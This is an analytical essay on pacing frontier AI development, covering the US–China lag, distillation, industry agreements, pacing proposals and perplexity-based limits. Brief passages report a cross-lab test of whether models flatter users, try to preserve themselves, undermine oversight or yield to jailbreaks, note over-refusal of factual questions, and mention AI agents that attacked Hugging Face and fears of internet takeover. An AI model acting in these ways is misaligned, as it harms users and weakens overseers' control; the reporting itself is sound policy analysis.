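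The lead passed between OpenAI and Google six times between March 2025 and March 2026, according to the May scores. Some of those changes may not be real, because the margins were tiny. For example, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in the May scores but was almost two points behind in an earlier set.

These counts leave out models that developers keep to themselves, so Anthropic comes third in the table even though it had Mythos Preview that spring. If the leader had a private model three months ahead of its best public one and nobody else had anything similar, the count would fall to one developer within three months, three within six and seven within a year. Followers may have private models too. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out that Chinese companies run models outsiders can't examine,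 so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it appears.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag is probably shorter mainly because the second figure covers a more recent period. NDTV reports a similar narrowing in the UK AI Security Institute's figures, which put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

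The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, it was five months behind, counting from when Google passed its score with Gemini 3 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Converting the score gap between Kimi and GPT-5.5 Pro into time, at 14 points a year, gives a lag of 6.6 months.

Other measures make the gap look much smaller. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model leading by just 2.7% in March. But a small percentage difference can represent many months of work. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's scale.

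A follower's position can also change within weeks. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (Korea Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. By late November, Kimi K3's successor scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware). A change in the index's method accounts for part of the difference.

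All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a slowdown, but it is harder to estimate because the follower's speed may depend on the leader's.

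### How much followers borrow

A December 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk argues that if the leading developers slowed down, Chinese developers probably would too, because much of their progress depends on American models. Its author compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding close behind another. People who oppose a slowdown often assume that Chinese developers would instead carry on at the same speed and overtake.

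The best-known way to follow a leading developer is distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. A follower can also adopt a method that a leader has already shown to work, or wait a few months and buy the same training exercises and data for much less. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

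Followers copy each other as well. DeepSeek publishes a strong base model, and other Chinese companies improve it with further training, according to an explanation relayed in AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*. If so, a slowdown at DeepSeek would also slow several of the other developers in the table.

ChinaTalk takes its main estimate of this borrowing from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. According to IFP, the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the lag that Epoch observes.

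A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each is worth 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is then like having two more doublings, or four times as many chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* makes this comparison.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of only about five to one. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would put China about eight months behind on computing power alone, which would leave little to explain by distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold computing advantage with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would mean a lead of 14 to 29 months, and followers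 would be borrowing much more than IFP thinks. IFP's ratio is probably more relevant than the national one because it compares the developers themselves, but converting either ratio into months is uncertain.

There is good evidence that distillation happens on a large scale. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. It is harder to determine how much those messages helped. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a small model can gain much more from a stronger model's examples than a model already close to the frontier can.

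The same article quotes Saif Khan's estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation. This estimate may share a source with IFP's figure, because Khan wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist and colleagues as part of IFP's team. Anthropic also has an interest here, because it sells the models that followers copy and supports tighter controls on China.

Beren (2026) disagrees with this account in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He accepts that a leader's outputs give a new model a useful start in reasoning, but thinks distillation is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Moonshot also denies that distillation explains Kimi K3, and credits changes to the model's design.

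### Holding models back or slowing their training

ChinaTalk considers two ways for American developers to slow down. In a release delay, they train models at the usual speed but wait longer to release them to the public. With input limits, they restrict what goes into training, such as computing power or the use of AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk expects input limits to shrink the United States' lead, though probably not eliminate it, and a release delay to preserve the real gap or even widen it.

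A simplified example shows why. Suppose the leaders are seven months ahead and everyone now releases models as soon as they are finished. A release delay holds back each of the leaders' models for six months. Input limits halve the leaders' speed for a year, so they make six months of progress instead of twelve. Either way, the models the public gets from the leaders are six months less advanced than they would have been. The table shows the gap afterwards, in months.

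| Share of the six months that followers also lose | Release delay: gap between public models | Release delay: gap between best models | Input limits: gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Half | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| All | 7 | 13 | 7 |

If followers don't depend on the leaders at all, both policies leave the public models only a month apart. If followers lose three of the six months of progress, the public gap falls from seven months to four under either policy. But under a release delay, the leaders would also have unreleased models six months ahead of their public ones, so the gap between the best models grows.

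A release delay best protects the American lead, but it does the least to prevent accidents inside the leading companies, because it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities at all. Nor would it have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a research model. Under input limits, the most capable model in the world would be six months less advanced than it would otherwise have been.

Input limits may also reduce the leaders' advantage less than they appear to. If American developers gave up half their computing power, their advantage in computing power would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. At 3.25 months of lead per doubling, the lead from computing power would shrink by a quarter, from 13 months to 9.75.

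Limiting the use of AI in research could have a larger effect. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news and commentary. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the increase to AI doing AI research. Giving up that part of the increase would reduce Anthropic's speed by about 40%, close to the halving in the example. METR's estimate is tentative because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

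### How long could the leaders slow down?

IFP's estimate can't show which row of the table is right. It measures how many months followers gain from distillation, but the right row depends on how fast they would progress with nothing new to copy.

Even so, the estimate suggests a range for how long followers would take to catch up if the leaders stopped completely. They would need seven months if they could build on what they already have at their usual speed, and might need as long as 13 if they first had to work out for themselves everything that distillation had given them. If the leaders slowed to half speed instead, they would keep their lead for 14 to 26 months. The lower figures seem safer to plan with, because a follower that has copied a skill still has it after the leader stops.

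ChinaTalk adds about two months to its estimate of the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models private, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The extra two months would give the leaders a little more time, but the figure is the author's personal estimate.

Chinese developers may also slow down for lack of chips. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites IFP's estimate that rented overseas computing power provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. A US rule has restricted renting since 19 November. By the same arithmetic, losing a quarter of their supply would set Chinese developers back about 1.3 months, and losing both sources 2.8 months. This fits the estimate in Tom's Hardware that the lag could grow to nine months.

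The loss would hurt some developers more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of advanced chips and other sources of income, while Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek must keep releasing models to attract investment. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was due in November but could be delayed until 2027, and the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that limits on computing power mainly affect the initial training of new flagship models, whereas limits on distillation would sooner affect updates to existing ones.

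American officials may not feel able to slow down even if their lead gives them time to. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer. She argues that China's supposed advantages in talent, electricity and data would not let it overtake the US during a slowdown. Electricity can't replace missing chips, for example, and 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. Her argument is persuasive for a pause of months, but over several years China could make more of its own chips, and researchers could move there to use them.

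### What could keep followers moving

A follower that already does its own research would lose less from a slowdown. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports two explanations for the ban: fear of angering the White House, and Zhang's view that copying Claude could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead. If the second explanation is right, ByteDance has accepted slower progress now so that it depends less on the leaders later.

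DeepSeek has also made important advances of its own, especially in getting more from fewer chips. ChinaTalk argues that American developers can adopt these advances too and have enough computing power to run more experiments. This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese developers would overtake American ones while both were racing, but a much weaker one if the American developers have agreed to stop experimenting.

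A country that is behind could also concentrate its computing power in one project. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that Google had only about 15% of the world's advanced computing power and OpenAI 5% to 10%, because many companies share the American total. In its scenario, China puts about a tenth of the world's total into one national project, enough to match OpenAI. The Chinese government would have to take chips from competing companies, and it might think this worthwhile only if a slowdown gave it a real chance to take the lead.

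A leader cannot easily hide some of its models' skills. Anthropic and OpenAI now conceal their models' full reasoning from users and try to detect distillation. Anthropic says early results suggest that this has cut the data followers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around it. But when a model works as an agent, its actions can't be hidden from customers, because it edits files and runs tests on their machines. ChinaTalk points out that a follower can record those actions, run the code to see which attempts worked, and train on the successful ones without seeing the reasoning. Programming is also the most useful skill for building the next model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation they copy, and notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model helped in its own training. A follower whose models can do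 useful research would depend less and less on the leaders.

A release delay would reduce this kind of copying while the leader kept the model private, but it wouldn't prevent theft. Even if the delay worked perfectly and left followers 13 months behind the leaders' best unreleased model, a follower that stole the model's weights would close the gap at once, although it would still need its own methods to build something better. The longer the leaders keep a model unreleased, the more a thief gains by taking it. Longer delays therefore require better security to protect the lead.

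### A rival that does not slow down

The biggest obstacle to a slowdown may be another American company. In autumn 2026, while Anthropic put off training its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product leader, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors.

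Followers can learn from whichever strong model is available. On Epoch's May scores, if OpenAI alone had held its models back for six months, followers could have switched to Google's, which were only 2.3 months behind OpenAI's. If Google had held back too, they could have used Anthropic's, which were 2.7 months behind, and if all three had held back, they could have used Meta's, which were 3.6 months behind. The three companies would have given up six months of sales from their newest models, but set back the models their followers could learn from by at most 3.6 months.

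## How far have developers managed to cooperate?

By December 2026 no group of frontier developers had agreed on a common limit to the speed of AI development, although the heads of several leading companies had endorsed the idea. Developers had cooperated on smaller matters for years, and those arrangements give some idea of which developers join and how well they keep promises that require sacrifices.

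### The standing arrangements

The table shows the main arrangements as they stood in 2025.

| Arrangement | Developers taking part | Notable absences | What members agree to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Mistral, all Chinese developers | Share safety information and fund research |
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | Publish a safety framework and stay within its limits |
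| EU Code of Practice | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI; xAI in part | Meta, the main Chinese developers | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office |
| US testing agreements of 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | All others | Give government testers access before release |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A company that warns its rivals about a new jailbreak gives away little of commercial value and would like the same in return. The forum cannot delay the release of a member's model.

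Sixteen companies went further in the Seoul commitments, made at a summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Four more companies joined later.

Ten months after the deadline, METR's survey listed twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so eight of the 20 signatories had not kept their promise to publish one. Zhipu and Mistral still had not done so in June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. Signing may not have led companies to publish, though, because a company that already plans to write a framework loses nothing by promising to.

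The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model is weaker than it sounds, because each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, and nobody has authority to declare a breach. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but the Seoul commitments contain no penalty.

Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI voluntarily, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that refuse must still comply by other means, so they gain less by staying out than they would if the code had no law behind it. This may be why Mistral signed in the summer of 2025, shortly after its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the act. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far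 beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially the rules on copyright.

xAI would probably have refused the safety chapter too if the code had been a single package. Separating the safety rules from more contentious ones can therefore get a reluctant developer to accept them. The code also lets developers give their safety frameworks to the AI Office and publish at most a summary, so Mistral may have a framework that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not see.

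In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first developers to make testing agreements with the US government. Later that year, the American and British AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The testers could report problems but could not stop a launch. They can test an open-weight model without the developer's consent, as the US institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) did with GLM-5.3, but only after its public release.

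### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August.

Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini would flatter users, try to preserve themselves or help with misuse, and whether they could undermine human oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own Claude models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks.

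OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would deceive, make factual errors, resist jailbreaks, and put a developer's instructions ahead of a user's. Both models were good at putting the developer's instructions first, but they resisted some jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

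Both companies published unflattering results about their own products, which they might not have done alone. But all the models were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a release. The companies also kept competing. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

### From a staff petition to the White House

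In mid-2026, developers began trying to agree on the pace of AI development. Tech Trenches says that in June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, and dismisses the offer as a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep. The criticism is fair to the extent that any single rival could prevent the slowdown by refusing. A pledge that depended on two or three named companies would have been easier for those companies to accept or refuse.

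In July, employees of several frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The first 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. A later copy lists 1,386 signatories.

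The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown itself, and those who added comments spoke in a personal capacity. Still, the list was useful. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" of the possible need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a developer may defect even though all its rivals privately want to cooperate, because it doesn't know that they do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the effort would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

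On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. AI was accelerating AI research, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be capable of taking over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps:

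- Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, independent assessors with lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

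For the last step, he suggested starting with the easiest subjects. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he would begin with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then move to testing before release, and finally to a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies came within hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". That evening Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and went further than the other two by promising that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust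 law.

Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat reported three days later that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and had pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He was defending each company's right to decide for itself. A company with that right may still be careful, but its rivals have no assurance that it will be.

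On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord brought in Meta and xAI, which had each rejected at least part of the EU's code. But it is voluntary and has no legal force. The six companies agreed to the parts of Amodei's plan that would burden them least, and the reported terms don't limit the pace of AI development.

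### A limit measured by perplexity

Any limit on the pace of AI development needs a measure of progress that rivals accept. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one, arguing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text after initial training (Pachocki, 2026).

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Let *pᵢ* be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Over *N* tokens its log-perplexity is

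*L* = −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)/*N*,

and its perplexity is *eᴸ*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. It would be as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores mean better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* report OpenAI's figures. The middle column converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

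| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model answers open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | OpenAI expects new abilities but doesn't know which |

Pachocki wants developers to commit to staying below a certain level until they can monitor models better, for example with a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning. He suggests a series of such limits, each with a milestone developers must reach before going further. He warns that AI could produce many advances in initial training in quick succession as soon as 2027.

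The proposal has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because perplexity would register at least some of the gains from using computing power more efficiently, which a cap would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who says that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from such gains.

But the scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the logarithms for the whole passage add up to 200. Dividing that total by the number of tokens gives a score of 0.8 for a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens, and 1.0 for one that splits it into 200. Developers could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead. They would also have to use the same test material, and OpenAI's comes from internal code that outsiders can't see. At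 present, no outsider can rerun the test on OpenAI's models, and rivals can't run it on their own models.

A more serious weakness is that perplexity reflects little of what a model gains from later training. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki acknowledges this, because teaching a model to reason makes it much more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between. Developers that reached such a limit could put all their computing power into later training. Pachocki proposes using other measurements too, but developers would have to rely mostly on those in a period like that one.

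PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* adds that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that different developers' scores are not directly comparable. The accuracy objection matters less because Pachocki wants to measure how powerful models might become, not whether people can trust their answers.

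OpenAI gave something up by publishing its scores, since rivals now know more about where it stands. That information could also make a race more dangerous, as it often does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The scores would do more for safety if they came with a limit that other developers accepted, but none had publicly agreed to one when Pachocki made his proposal.

### What the companies announced on 30 November

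Eight days later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chair called for limits within hours of one another, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a law on developers at or near the frontier. According to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), the law would require developers to assess risks before training, internal use and release, to submit to outside testing, and to admit embedded evaluators. They would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. A regulator could stop training or release if a model's safeguards fell short of its capabilities.

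Anthropic applied a weaker version of this to itself. It would delay its next model's initial training by at least six weeks, and longer if its safety work was not ready by January. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued, and that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during this period.

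Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meta was less than a month behind Anthropic on Epoch's scores from May, so a six-week delay could put Anthropic behind Meta. But Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay, so it would probably lose less than six weeks.

Outsiders cannot confirm the delay. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether the company had finished initial training on one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose a sham pause.

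Anthropic's 14-day rule is much weaker than the 60- to 90-day wait the company wants Congress to impose. If each model takes 90 days to build and developers need its help to start the next one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13%. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40% to 50%. These figures are upper limits, because researchers would keep working with an older model while they waited. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

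OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, was more ambitious in principle but less specific. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that these limits could rise over time, and that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that the statement specifies no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

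VandeHei and Allen report that Hassabis endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. But Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him in August, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep humans in charge of AI systems that improve one another, but his reported remarks include no offer to slow down. A rival trying to predict Google's schedule should probably give more weight to Kavukcuoglu's remarks than to Hassabis's endorsement.

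### Endorsements, promises and conduct

The companies look much more united in what they endorsed than in what they did.

| Company | Endorsed | Promised, beyond the accord | Did by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pacing, with a law to enforce it | Embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait | Began work with evaluators; postponed its next model's initial training |
| OpenAI | Pacing and limits on superintelligence | Embedded evaluators; never to surrender human control | Paused work on its most capable models for 11 days; published its perplexity scores |
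| Google | The direction of Amodei's plan; a global pact | Nothing specific reported | Released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks |
| Meta | No industry-wide slowdown | Nothing specific reported | Delayed a Muse model |
| xAI | Amodei's essay, in a few words from Musk | Nothing specific reported | No delay reported |

OpenAI has made some progress on its promise about evaluators. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had announced some form of them by early December. OpenAI's 11-day pause came after its own controls failed, so the pause is better evidence of how the company responds to an accident than of a commitment to pacing.

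Events so far also partly test what Amodei calls the race to the top, his theory that a company can improve the whole industry by setting an example that rivals copy to attract staff and customers. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Embedded evaluators fit the theory fairly well, since OpenAI agreed to them within hours. Training delays fit it less well. Anthropic had disclosed its delay to investors in October, and there is no report that a rival postponed a model to match it.

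### What stood in the way

Beliefs about the danger don't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI had no agreement. Their leaders said similar things on the same day, and each company made some sacrifice. Beliefs matter more for Meta, whose chief executive doubted that the whole industry needed to slow down, and perhaps for developers in China, where Berkowitz saw no comparable change of mind.

The companies also disagreed about what to limit. Amodei would slow the use of new models in research, while Pachocki would cap what initial training may achieve. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers tests of capabilities but has not named a specific measure. Developers could use both approaches, so the disagreement looks more like an unfinished negotiation than a fundamental conflict.

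Legal risk explains only part of the delay. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and these could well include an agreement among rivals on when to train or release models. But no company needs a competitor's permission to let evaluators in, publish its perplexity scores or wait 14 days before using a new model, so legal risk can't explain why others have not taken those steps.

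The clearest evidence of competitive pressure comes from Amodei's proposals. He thinks everyone should wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days. Amodei assessed the danger in both cases, and no law stops Anthropic from waiting longer. The gap of 46 to 76 days roughly measures how much more restraint he thinks is justified when rivals must do the same. Some of the gap may reflect concern about lost revenue, and some a fear that a less careful company would take the lead, but the two motives are hard to separate from outside.

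OpenAI described the obstacle as a lack of assurance. It said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". In a stag hunt, a developer in that position could cooperate if it trusted the others enough. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same thing, because it also benefits if rivals slow down in the belief that it will cooperate. Public support for pacing therefore can't show which situation the developers are in. Restraint that puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage is better evidence, and by that standard Anthropic and OpenAI have shown some willingness to cooperate, while xAI has shown very little.

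### The charge that the leaders want to shut out rivals

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, offered a less charitable explanation on the night of the September essay. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their campaign was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. The companies partly met his challenge. Anthropic had postponed a training run by late October, and OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models, though only for 11 days.

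Sacks repeated the charge after Amodei's second essay. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the proposed rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would be too much for businesses with many small, customised models. Amodei would answer that his law applies only to developers at or near the frontier. VandeHei and Allen give another reply, that small downloadable models can be dangerous because users can remove their safeguards. The two replies are hard to reconcile, because a law that exempts small models does nothing about the danger they pose, and if the law covers them, Sacks is right about the cost.

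Tech Trenches makes a stronger version of the charge, about companies trying to reach the frontier. They would need the same audits, evaluators and government tests as the leaders. If these cost $50 million a year (an invented figure), Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a challenger with revenue of $500 million would pay 10%. Some challengers might give up, leaving the leaders with fewer competitors.

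A company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to ask for the rules on pace. A waiting period sets back most the company whose new model would have put it furthest ahead, and a ceiling on capability lets followers catch up while the leaders stand still. Amodei also opposes letting compliance shield companies from lawsuits, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want that protection.

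Anthropic's private lobbying gives some reason for suspicion. Tech Trenches describes a leaked draft bill from October that would have overridden several kinds of state safety rules, but Amodei wrote in an essay the following month that states should be free to go further in most areas. Before the essay appeared, and two days after the press reported on the draft, Anthropic promised to revise it. But overriding state rules would have made compliance easier for small developers too, so the draft is better evidence that Anthropic wanted lighter regulation than that it wanted to exclude competitors.

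The charge therefore applies most strongly to the fixed costs of testing and auditing, which lawmakers could reduce without giving up the safety rules. For example, a government could pay for the tests or charge developers in proportion to their revenue. If the leading companies opposed such changes, Sacks would have much better evidence for his view of their motives.

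## Can an agreement hold among developers that differ this much?

Paying for small developers' audits might satisfy Sacks, but it would not persuade a developer that sees little danger or show a willing developer whether its rivals were keeping their word. Each of the main proposals for keeping an agreement in force addresses only one such difference between developers.

### Commitments that depend on others

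Conditional commitments suit developers that would hold back only if others did too. The developers write a common restriction and agree how many of them must sign before it takes effect. Until then, signatories can carry on as before, so a developer that signs early loses nothing if its rivals refuse. Once enough have signed, the restriction starts for all of them on the same day.

Whether an agreement can hold depends a lot on how many signatures it needs. Suppose five developers could each give up a risky kind of training. A developer that does so loses 3, and its restraint is worth 1 to every developer, itself included. If *k* developers hold back, each of them gets *k* − 3 and each of the others gets *k*. A developer that holds back alone gets −2, but if all five hold back, each gets 2.

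| Signatures needed | If all five see the benefit | If one will never sign |
|---|---|---|
| Five | All sign and get 2 each | The agreement never starts, and everyone gets 0 |
| Four | Four sign and get 1 each, while the fifth does better outside, with 4 | Four sign and get 1 each, while the holdout gets 4 |
| Three | Three sign and get 0 each, no better than having no agreement | The same |

When all five developers must sign, none gains by staying out, because any refusal ends the agreement. But this also lets a single holdout block the other four. Lowering the threshold to four removes that veto, but it also tempts a willing developer to stay out and let the others do the work.

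Treaties show both effects. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 countries that together produced at least 55% of emissions, and it took effect within a year of its adoption in 2015. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did, a condition similar to the test ban's. A pledge that took effect once developers with, say, 70% of the computing power at the frontier had signed would be more like the Paris agreement.

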